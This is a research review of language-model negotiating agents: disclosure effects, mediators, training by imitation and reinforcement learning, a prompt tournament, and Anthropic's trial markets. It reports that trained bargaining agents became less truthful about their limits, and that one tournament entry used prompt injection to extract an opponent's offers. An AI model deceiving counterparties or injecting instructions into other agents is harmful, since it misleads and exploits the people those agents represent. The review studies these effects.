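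When the surplus was large, all the pairs that included GPT-5.1 scored worse with full disclosure. GPT-5.1 tended to raise its demands in its last offer. With full disclosure, it did so in 13 of 17 final offers to its own copies and 53 of 70 to other models, about 76 percent in both cases. Because GPT-5.1 does this whichever model it faces, an experimenter who saw only the mixed pairs could mistake the habit for an effect of pairing different models.

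Knowing the other agent's exact values can also change which deal the agents choose. In another of the markets, two agents exchanged goods. Suppose A has four units of X and B has four units of Y. A values each X at 45 and each Y at 55, while B values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. If they swap all four units, A gains 40 and B gains 360, for a total of 400. If A gives only one X for the four Y, A gains 175 and B gains 75, for a total of 250. If A knows B's exact values, it can tell that B would still profit from giving four units for one, but it can't be sure of this if it knows only that B prefers X.

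The effect of full disclosure varied by model. It lowered the gains of GPT-5.1 agents trading among themselves from 97.2 to 88.4 percent of the maximum, but raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72.1 to 85.6 percent, partly because they found better trades. Mixed pairs showed a similar pattern: the pair of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points where one side had more room to take a larger share, while the pair of Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained between 10.8 and 23.8 points. Good exchanges were harder to find with ten goods to trade instead of two, and full disclosure then raised the gains of nine of the ten models in self-play.

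### What a mediator adds

Knowing the exact values helps agents find a good deal but can also encourage them to hold out for more. A mediator can use the values without passing them on. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with four models in 30 of the two-good markets. A third copy of the same model, instructed to maximise the total gain, proposed one trade, which the other two could each privately accept or reject.

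With full information, the mediator's proposals led to nearly the largest possible total gain. The same agents bargaining directly did better with coarse information than with full disclosure. When exact values weren't available, direct bargaining did better than mediation because the agents could learn about each other by talking, while the mediator had to base its proposal on the information it already had.

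The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving information to a third party, because the mediator also had a different aim from the bargainers and followed a different procedure. All three agents ran on the same model, so the test doesn't show whether a mediator would help two companies' agents that bargain badly together. The experimenters also gave the mediator the two sides' true values. In a real market, it would have to ask the two sides for them, and would face the limits that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for any such broker.

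A mediator also can't overcome incompatible commitments that the agents' developers have already made. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue for mediation earlier, when principals decide how to design their agents. They model that decision as a game, show that its equilibria can be collectively harmful, and discuss forms of mediation that could change the incentives. For example, a mediator could propose that both developers lower their agents' demands before release, though each would still have to believe that the other had complied.

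## Experiments that train language models to bargain

The mixed-pair experiments used models as their developers had released them. A company can also train a model further on negotiation, and researchers have tried several ways to do this since 2017. Most of the resulting agents earned more from the partners they practised with. Their results with other partners varied much more, and depended partly on the reward they received in training when a deal failed.

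### From imitating people to earning points

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) paid people online to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) by exchanging messages. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points for the whole set, and both got nothing if they didn't agree. The researchers collected 5,808 of these dialogues and trained a small network to predict what people wrote. The network produced fluent messages but compromised too readily.

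The researchers then had a copy of the network negotiate with the original about 4,000 times, and reinforced the copy's messages when it scored above its running average. They kept the original fixed because when both networks changed, their messages drifted away from human language. They also tried adding a planning step. Before each message, the program drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the highest average score.

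| Training and planning | Agreement with the imitation network | Agreement with people | Own score with people, completed deals | Own score with people, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9% | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Imitation and planning | 92.9% | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Imitation and reward | 89.9% | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Imitation, reward and planning | 94.4% | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 |

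Every addition raised the agreement rate with the imitation network and lowered it with people. The version with both additions did very well in the deals it closed with people, but it closed so few that its average score was slightly below plain imitation's. It often repeated the same demand in different words. The imitation network tended to accept the demand eventually, but people often chose to end without a deal and get nothing.

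Those people may have had little to lose by walking away. When Lewis and colleagues collected their dialogues, they paid 15 cents per dialogue and a 5-cent bonus only for a perfect score, so people earned the same from a poor deal as from no deal. If the researchers used the same terms in the tests, people bargaining over their own money might have walked away less often.

### What a failed deal earns

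The reward for failure affects how hard an agent learns to push. Suppose a seller's agent can ask for 50 cents of the rice's $1 surplus, which its training partner accepts 90 percent of the time, or for 80 cents, which the partner accepts 60 percent of the time. Its average reward is

if failure earns nothing: 0.9 × 50 = 45 cents for the lower demand, 0.6 × 80 = 48 cents for the higher

if failure costs 20 cents: 45 − 0.1 × 20 = 43 cents for the lower demand, 48 − 0.4 × 20 = 40 cents for the higher

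With no penalty for losing a deal, the agent learns to demand 80 cents and loses four deals in ten. Any penalty above 10 cents makes the lower demand of 50 cents better. Which demand is better also depends on the partner. If a different buyer accepts 80 cents only 40 percent of the time, that demand earns 32 cents on average, so an agent that has learned to make it would do better to ask for 50. The reward-trained network had much the same problem when bargaining with people.

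To train a model by imitation, a developer collects negotiations, removes unsuitable ones, splits the rest into single turns, and teaches the model to predict each turn from the conversation so far. The model receives no reward, so a failed deal affects training only if it stays in the collection. If the developer keeps only successful dialogues, the model sees no examples of when to walk away.

In self-play with filtering, a model generates its own training examples. Two copies of the model negotiate many times, and the developer keeps the dialogues that scored above average. The developer trains the model to imitate these, then repeats the process with the improved model. A failed deal scores zero, so the filter removes it whenever the average is positive.

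Reinforcement learning on the agent's own surplus uses the poor results too. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same negotiation several times and the algorithm compares the results:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four attempts receive rewards of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, their advantages are about 1.6, 0.2, −0.9 and −0.9. Training makes the messages that led to the best deal much more likely and those from the failed talks less likely. Adding the same amount to all four rewards would not change the advantages, which depend instead on how much worse a failure is than a poor deal.

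Multi-agent reinforcement learning with a cooperative term trains both sides and takes account of the partner's gains. Examples include prosocial rewards and Advantage Alignment. If the reward is the whole surplus and failure earns zero, the demand for 50 cents earns 90 cents on average and the demand for 80 cents earns 60, so pushing harder no longer increases the reward. But we can learn little about breakdowns from the cooperative training that Piche and colleagues tested in Trust-and-Split, because that game scales down excessive claims instead of cancelling the deal.

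### Self-play with different objectives

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used filtered self-play in the game with books, hats and balls. They varied how much the partner's score counted:

reward = own score + λ × partner's score

λ is 0 in the ordinary game, 1 in the fully cooperative game, and −1 in the strictly competitive game. Two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games in each round of training, for up to ten rounds. The researchers also tested the models in 1,175 games with people, who earned 20 cents a point in the ordinary game and 10 cents in the cooperative one.

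| Game | Agreement with its own copy, before and after training | Agreement with people, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.8% → 96.4% | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Cooperative | 6.8% → 91.0% | 32.7% → 64.0% |

Training made GPT-3.5 reach agreement more often with people as well as with copies of itself, unlike the reward training of 2017. But the model could barely play before training. It invented items, contradicted what it had just agreed to and broke the format. In the ordinary game, the share of inconsistent messages fell from 27 to 6 percent. When the researchers left out games that ended without a deal, further rounds of training no longer raised the model's scores with people. It had learned to complete a negotiation, which newer models can usually do already, but had learned little about getting better terms.

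The results were different under strict competition, where a failed game earns zero and the side with fewer points in an uneven deal gets a negative reward, so that side would have done better not to agree. Few games produced a positive score, so Liao and colleagues also kept agreements that scored zero for training. Copies of the model learned to agree with each other more often, but about 95 percent of games with people failed in preliminary tests, and results against GPT-4 didn't improve.

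The model had learned to write down its partner's share in the final proposal instead of its own. If two copies of the model agree that one gets two books and the other gets one, they write down one and two, which still add up to three. But if the model is due two books and a person is due one, both write down one, and the deal fails. Like the lever choices in Other-Play, this convention works only with a partner from the same training.

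### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate price negotiations they had generated between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then trained the models with GRPO against a fixed GPT-4.1. They tested every version against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not used in training. Each test had 400 scenarios in which a profitable deal was possible and 400 in which none was.

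The table shows the share of the surplus that the smaller model won as a buyer in completed deals.

| Stage of training | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% |

Imitation made the model bargain harder, which increased its share but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning raised the deal rate again but erased the gain in share. The share rose and then fell against both opponents, so neither change was specific to GPT-4.1. A model seems to take on the firmness of whoever it imitates. Imitating people produced a soft negotiator in 2017, while imitating DeepSeek-R1, whose instructions included advice on negotiation strategy, produced a firm one.

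Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to their reward. A failed deal earned no points for surplus, but neither did a deal at a loss, so the model had little reason to walk away from bad terms. In scenarios with no profitable price, the smaller model, selling to o3-mini, originally accepted a loss 4 percent of the time. This fell to 0.25 percent after imitation and rose to 6.5 percent after reinforcement learning. The larger model never exceeded 0.25 percent as a seller, so greater capability may prevent the problem even with the same reward.

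### Reinforcement learning on one side's surplus

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained only a buyer, with no imitation stage. Its reward for a completed deal was

(buyer's limit − price) / |buyer's limit − seller's cost|

The buyer was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and it practised on 802 products from Amazon price records. The seller was a copy of the same model, which the software stopped from selling below cost. The reward was 0 if the deal failed. An offer above the buyer's limit ended the talks with a reward of −1.

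The buyer quickly learned to open with lower offers. Between training steps 12 and 20, it offered so little that the seller kept refusing, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. Average reward stopped rising because the gains from a few very cheap purchases only offset the failed deals. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and the deal rate recovered. After step 30 it lowered them again but still closed about 90 percent of deals by arguing for longer. In one test, the buyer could spend up to $56 on a product listed at $70. The original model offered $50 and then went straight to $56, while the trained model opened at $10 and bought the product for $30.

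Training raised the buyer's agreement rate from 73.4 to 92.0 percent with the seller it had trained against, and raised its share of the surplus in completed deals from 24 to 84 percent. With GPT-5.4, a seller it had not trained against, its agreement rate rose from 60.5 to 75.0 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached agreement with the same GPT-5.4 seller in 92.6 percent of cases and a GPT-5.4 buyer did so in 91.4 percent, so the seller wasn't especially difficult.

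The buyer's owner might still prefer the trained model. Its average reward against the GPT-5.4 seller was 0.408, compared with 0.182 for the GPT-5.4 buyer. The size of this advantage is uncertain because Liu and colleagues also report 0.408 as the trained buyer's share in completed deals, which is hard to reconcile with the average if a quarter of the talks earned nothing. If 0.408 is only the share in completed deals, the average would be about 0.31, still well above 0.182.

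A seller facing several buyers has less to lose if one negotiation fails. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that a seller trained on its profits learned to test buyers with high prices and find the ones who would pay most. The seller's strategies also worked on buyers with unfamiliar negotiating styles and budgets, though a buyer with a new style doesn't necessarily run on a different base model.

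### Training the buyer, the seller or both

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-8B, one as a buyer, one as a seller, and one in both roles with a single set of adjustments. Each agent's reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They used GRPO and a related algorithm, CISPO, and compared each trained agent with the original model on identical scenarios.

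When the trained agent knew both sides' limits, buyer training lowered the price by about 45 percent of the surplus. Seller training raised it by 35 percent with GRPO and 47 percent with CISPO, but the agreement rate fell by 13 points with the GRPO seller and 28 with the CISPO seller. The average price in the CISPO seller's deals was above the buyer's limit, so the buyers would have done better on the open market.

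The original Qwen3-8B, which played the buyer, often accepted prices above its own limit, and the seller learned to exploit this. A buyer that enforced its limit would have refused those prices, and the deal would have failed unless the seller backed down.

Training also made the agents less honest, although the researchers had not rewarded deception. GPT-5.2 rated how truthfully each agent described its limit, on a scale from 0 to 4. The trained buyer's rating fell by about 0.35 when it knew both limits, and the trained seller's fell by 0.44 or 0.72, depending on the algorithm. Lying about a limit can improve a deal, but it can also prevent one, as the failed sale between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1 suggested.

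The jointly trained model didn't reach an even split when it bargained with its own copy. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favour, and the agents closed fewer deals than two copies of the original model. With CISPO, the share of surplus realised fell from 90.0 to 83.1 percent when only the buyer knew both limits.

### Whether instruction tuning makes models agreeable

Before release, developers usually train a language model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Liu and colleagues suggest that this instruction tuning makes models too polite and sympathetic to bargain well. Consistent with this, their original Qwen buyer opened close to its limit and offered more than its limit in about 10 percent of negotiations.

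But a model that gives a lot away doesn't always make more deals, because concessions can encourage the other side to wait for more. That buyer reached agreement in only 73.4 percent of cases, compared with 91.8 percent for a GPT-5.4 buyer that kept more of the surplus. In a tournament of five off-the-shelf models that Bergemann and colleagues ran, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the largest concessions of any buyer and had both the smallest share of the surplus and the lowest agreement rate, 86.4 percent. It did much better as a seller, so its weakness was partly due to its role.

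The evidence that instruction tuning makes models too willing to compromise is weak, because none of these studies compared a model before and after instruction tuning. The model that Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017 was also too willing to compromise, and it had only learned to imitate people, so human writing may be enough to produce some of this tendency. A better test would run the same negotiations with a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, giving both a few neutral examples to help them follow the format.

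Reinforcement learning can stop a model from giving value away. The Qwen buyer's rate of offers above its limit fell from about 10 percent to 0.1 percent, and its share of the surplus more than tripled. Reinforcement learning had no such effect in the experiments of Bergemann and colleagues, where the smaller model ended with about the same share it started with. Their reward penalized losses less, and they started from an imitation-trained model that already lost deals by holding out for better terms. The studies also used different models and opponents, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

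An agent's tone does not reliably show whether the habit has gone. In one sale of salt, Miceli-Barone and colleagues' jointly trained model still wrote that it wanted a fair price for both parties. It asked for $7.00, and the deal closed at $6.50, above the buyer's limit of $6.17.

### Partners with bargaining training of their own

None of these experiments paired two agents that had been trained separately to bargain. The 2017 network and the GPT-3.5 models bargained with people, and the Qwen models of Bergemann and colleagues and Liu and colleagues bargained with off-the-shelf models they hadn't trained against. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested their agents only against the original Qwen3-8B or a copy of the trained model. These tests show whether a strategy works beyond its training partner, but not what happens when two companies both train their agents to bargain hard.

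An agent trained against off-the-shelf partners may learn to expect concessions, so two such agents could each wait for the other to concede until time runs out, as some hand-written programs did in Renting's tournament. But training could also make agents better at recognising when the other side won't concede, as the buyer in the Amazon experiment seems to have learned to do after its early deadlock. The experiments so far don't show which effect would be stronger.

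Two research groups could each train one model to buy and sell, without sharing methods or letting the models practise together, and then measure the mixing effect between the two models. They could repeat the training with a penalty for failed deals to test whether agents that push less hard against familiar partners also reach more deals with unfamiliar ones.

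## Competitions and trial markets with language-model agents

Most people who send an agent to bargain will choose an existing model and write instructions for it. A competition run from MIT and two trial markets at Anthropic give some idea of how much each choice matters. Agents with different instructions got very different results in the competition, but in the markets the model seemed to matter more than the instructions.

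### A tournament of prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published the study (MIT Sloan, 2026). The format resembled ANAC's, but entrants wrote instructions in ordinary language instead of programs, and every agent ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

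In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each exercise, each pair of agents negotiated twice, swapping roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. Entrants could practise beforehand on the sale of a lamp and, before the final, on a rental contract. The organisers warned them not to tailor their prompts to the practice cases.

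A prompt such as "open high, and never go below your limit" adds a hand-specified strategy to a learned one, because the model's trained habits still determine how high it opens. To reduce the influence of those habits, the organisers began every agent's instructions by telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the advice that followed. In pilot tests, agents followed their prompts more closely with this preface.

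The preface can't remove what the network learned in training, and the network still needs that training to understand what "open high" means. But the preface probably gave the prompts more influence than they would have in ordinary use.

The organisers scored each agent on the value it captured, the joint value it helped create, the impression it left on the other side, and the number of messages it needed. An agent gained nothing if it failed to agree on a price, and got 500 points out of a possible 3,500 if it failed to agree on a contract.

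Agents reached a deal in 75 percent of the negotiations over the table, 68 percent over the chair, 69 percent over the employment contract and 63 percent over the rental contract. Each agent gained $37.34 on average from the table negotiations, or about $75 per pair. Since a quarter of those negotiations produced no gain, a completed sale must have been worth about $100 to the two sides together. The same calculation gives about $80 for the chair. In these price negotiations, each side's alternative to a deal was the same every time, so there was always a price that suited both, and the agents lost that value whenever they failed to agree.

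Results varied widely between agents. In the chair negotiations, the least successful agent reached a deal 40 percent of the time and the most successful 86 percent. Average gains ranged from $9.80 to $49.13. All the agents shared a base model and faced almost the same opponents, and each played 392 negotiations in every exercise of the final, so differences in their prompts must account for most of this spread. No agent negotiated with a copy of itself, so the results can't show whether pairing different prompts, rather than identical ones, affects outcomes.

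### Warmth and dominance

To find out whether friendly or forceful agents did better, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests, such as by opening with an ambitious offer. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and these ratings agreed well with the model's.

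Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals in all four exercises. The published estimates imply that 20 extra points of warmth raised the agreement rate by 4 or 5 percentage points in the contract negotiations. The table shows how 20 extra points of either quality changed an agent's own gain. A dash marks an estimate that wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Exercise | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, completed deals | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, completed deals |
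|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$2.40 | −$2.40 | – | – |
| Chair | +$1.20 | – | +$1.20 | +$1.60 |
| Employment contract | +45 points | −13 points | – | +11 points |
| Rental contract | +90 points | −36 points | – | – |

In three of the four exercises, warm agents accepted slightly worse terms when they made a deal. They still earned more overall because they made more deals, which also explains most of the joint value they created. A completed employment contract was worth about 4,300 points to the two sides together, with little variation, while a failed negotiation was worth 1,000. Among completed contracts, warmth had no significant effect on the total.

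Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominant agents cause more breakdowns, but their estimates show no significant link between dominance and reaching a deal in any of the four exercises. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. But the length may result from disagreement, since agents whose positions are far apart will also talk for longer.

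All these effects are small, and warmth and dominance together explained 1 percent or less of the variation in what agents earned from individual negotiations. Entrants chose their agents' style, so those who asked for warmth may have written better prompts in other ways. GPT-4o-mini may also respond to friendly messages more readily than another developer's model would.

The 157 entrants who submitted a prompt in both rounds moved in the opposite direction. After seeing how their agents compared with others, they wrote prompts that were, on average, less warm and more dominant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competition may have led them to put dominance ahead of warmth. If companies respond to each other in the same way, their agents could become more dominant over time even if warmer ones would earn more.

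### An attack and a preparation routine

Warmth and dominance don't explain why two of the entries did well. One, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, sending a message that the receiving model mistakes for an instruction. The message told the other agent to reveal the offers it was prepared to make. If that agent later made a worse offer, Inject+Voss replied "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

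Inject+Voss was among the best agents at capturing value, but its overall rank fell because it placed in the bottom 12 percent for the impression it left on the other side. The language models playing the opponents rated that impression. In a separate check on 228 negotiations, such ratings correlated moderately with those of the human participants (r = 0.58). The ratings also depended heavily on whether the talks ended in a deal. In the table negotiations, 20 extra points of warmth raised them by roughly 0.2 across all talks, but by less than 0.01 in those that ended in a deal. Inject+Voss may therefore have ranked low partly because some of its talks failed, and not only because they were unpleasant.

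Because the agents shared a base model, GPT-4o-mini, an attack that worked on one was likely to work on many others. A different developer's model might ignore the hidden instruction or have its own exploitable weakness. A principal choosing an agent therefore has to consider how well the base model keeps secrets as well as how well it bargains.

The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations took a more conventional approach. Its prompt required the model to prepare in writing before making an offer, a technique known as chain-of-thought reasoning. The model had to work through its role and goals, the importance of each term, its acceptable price range and walk-away point, the other side's likely priorities, and possible strategies. It also had to keep all of this hidden from the other agent.

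This agent ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and left the second-best impression of any entrant. Because the prompt combined several instructions, it is unclear from the competition how much of the agent's success came from the written reasoning, the checklist or the secrecy. Many newer models also reason before answering without being prompted, which might reduce the agent's advantage.

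### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which people exchanged their own belongings, whereas the competition's goods were imaginary. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each conversation into a prompt and gave every participant a budget of $100.

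The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone. They followed requests about style closely. One participant asked his agent to sound like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it kept that voice while selling a toy dog.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference, or which market's deals would be carried out, until they had completed a survey. The deals carried out were those from an all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 from more than 500 listed items. All the comparisons between Opus and Haiku therefore come from markets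 in which no goods changed hands.

In the mixed markets, participants made about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus was selling it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Anthropic found that Opus got $3.64 more on average. A broken folding bicycle, for instance, went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

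A second estimate used all 782 completed deals and separated the two roles. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. If these two effects add up, an item sold by Opus to Haiku would cost $5.13 more than the same item sold by Haiku to Opus, which is about a quarter of the average price of $20.05.

Anthropic notes that the completed deals weren't a random sample. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the estimates reflect both that skill and its bargaining skill. The results also give little information about breakdowns between badly matched agents, because they are based on completed deals and an agent that failed to agree with one buyer could try another.

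### Whether people noticed

The participants didn't clearly notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

In the survey, participants also saw their results from all four markets and ranked them from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher.

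This is weaker evidence than it may appear. At least 20 of the 28 users would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if two thirds of all users preferred their results with Opus, a sample of 28 would fail to show a significant difference more often than not. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence because they are almost identical. People may find it hard to detect a loss of two or three dollars on a used item with no fixed price, but a company might notice the same percentage loss on a large contract.

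Anthropic also checked whether asking an agent to bargain aggressively helped. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was about $1 and not significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. Anthropic concluded that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions. It acknowledged some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

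### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Agents running on Claude then used an open trading floor to find each employee a book they would enjoy.

This time, Anthropic could measure how well each agent understood its owner, because the owner ranked ten books and the agent ranked the same books based on the chat. On average, the agent put 61 percent of the pairs of books in the same order as its owner, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It also reports that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners.

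An agent can therefore bargain competently and still miss a good deal because its game model gets its own side's payoffs wrong. Suppose two people would each prefer the other's book, and each agent has a 61 percent chance of recognising this. If the agents' errors are independent, both will recognise it and make the swap only 37 percent of the time. If both people would rather keep their own books, the same error rate gives a 15 percent chance that both agents get this wrong and trade. In a similar case from Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

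A longer interview might fix these mistakes, and so might letting the owner approve a deal before it became final, but better bargaining wouldn't.

After the live market, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The base model affected the agents' negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal provides, because Anthropic could change either factor while keeping the people and books the same.

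### Why prompts mattered more in the competition

The competition and the markets appear to give different results on how much a good prompt helps. Much of the difference arises because their designs varied different factors.

| | Competition | Project Deal | Project Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4o-mini for every agent | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, assigned at random in two markets | Claude, with different models in the reruns |
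| Instructions | Full strategies written to win prizes | Prices, wishes and style from a short interview | Tastes from a short chat, with different instructions in the reruns |
| Could an agent try another partner? | No | Yes | Yes |

Every agent in the competition used the same base model, so the results couldn't show whether the model matters, only that prompts produce large differences when nothing else varies. Unlike Anthropic's participants, the entrants also tested complete strategies, saw the results and revised them. Someone who tells an interviewer to "negotiate hard" leaves nearly all the decisions to the model.

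The studies agree more closely on tone. In the competition, 20 extra points of dominance were worth $1.20 per negotiation over the chair, out of a surplus of about $80, and had no detectable effect on the number of deals. The researchers could detect such a small gain because they had tens of thousands of negotiations, whereas Project Deal had 782 completed deals among 69 people.

Project Deal had so little data that it could easily have missed effects of a useful size. Anthropic estimated that asking an agent to be aggressive raised the chance of selling an item by 5.2 percentage points (p = 0.43), which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −8 to 18 points. For aggressive buyers, the interval runs from a saving of about $3.30 per item to an extra cost of about $4.50. That range includes the $2.45 saved by using Opus instead of Haiku. Project Deal therefore shows that the base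 model mattered but can't rule out that instructions mattered just as much.

Project Swap did find a larger effect for the model, but this comparison depends on how different the models and the instructions are. A developer's best and smallest models differ widely, while two polite prompts that differ by a sentence or two are nearly the same strategy. Most prompts in the competition also performed fairly similarly. The standard deviation of the agents' average gains from the chair was $4.59, about 6 percent of the surplus, though the best and worst were $39 apart. A company that already has a sensible prompt might gain more from a better model, but one with a very bad prompt should probably fix the prompt first.

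A more direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers could take 20 of the competition's prompts, run each on models from three developers, and have all 60 agents negotiate with one another and with their own copies. If a prompt ranked high on one model and low on another, its success would depend on the model's learned habits. Researchers could use the same data to test for a mixing effect between the developers' models. They can't do this with data from the live markets, because Anthropic's models were on both sides of every deal.

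Other features of the markets limit what we can infer from them about business. The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade inexpensive goods with colleagues. One asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want his co-workers to think of him as a haggler. Anthropic says that it didn't make Project Deal especially competitive, and that companies' agents might face very different incentives. It also sells the models it compared, so an independent replication would be valuable. Press reports such as The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* repeat the company's figures and don't provide a separate check.

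### Agents that companies already use

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan. Vaccaro and colleagues, citing a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article, write that Walmart's system manages more supplier contracts than human negotiators could deal with individually. They also cite a 2023 CNBC report on AI agents that negotiated a legal contract with each other.

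These accounts are evidence that companies use negotiating agents. They don't show that the agents get good terms, or how often agents from different developers fail to agree, since a company's agent may be negotiating with a person at the supplier.

Claims about performance need more support, particularly when they come from a firm that sells the software. Suppose a vendor's agent contacts 100 suppliers with contracts of equal size, and 60 of them agree to an average discount of 3 percent. The vendor could truthfully advertise savings of 3 percent on completed deals, but the customer has saved only 1.8 percent across all 100 contracts. A human buyer who got 2.5 percent from 90 of the suppliers would have saved 2.25 percent. But if the customer had no staff to contact these suppliers, it would have saved nothing without the agent, which may well have been worth its cost.

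An independent evaluation would randomly assign similar contracts to the agent or to human buyers and count failed negotiations as well as successful ones. To provide evidence on bargaining between AI agents, it would also have to record whether the supplier used an agent and which base model that agent ran on.
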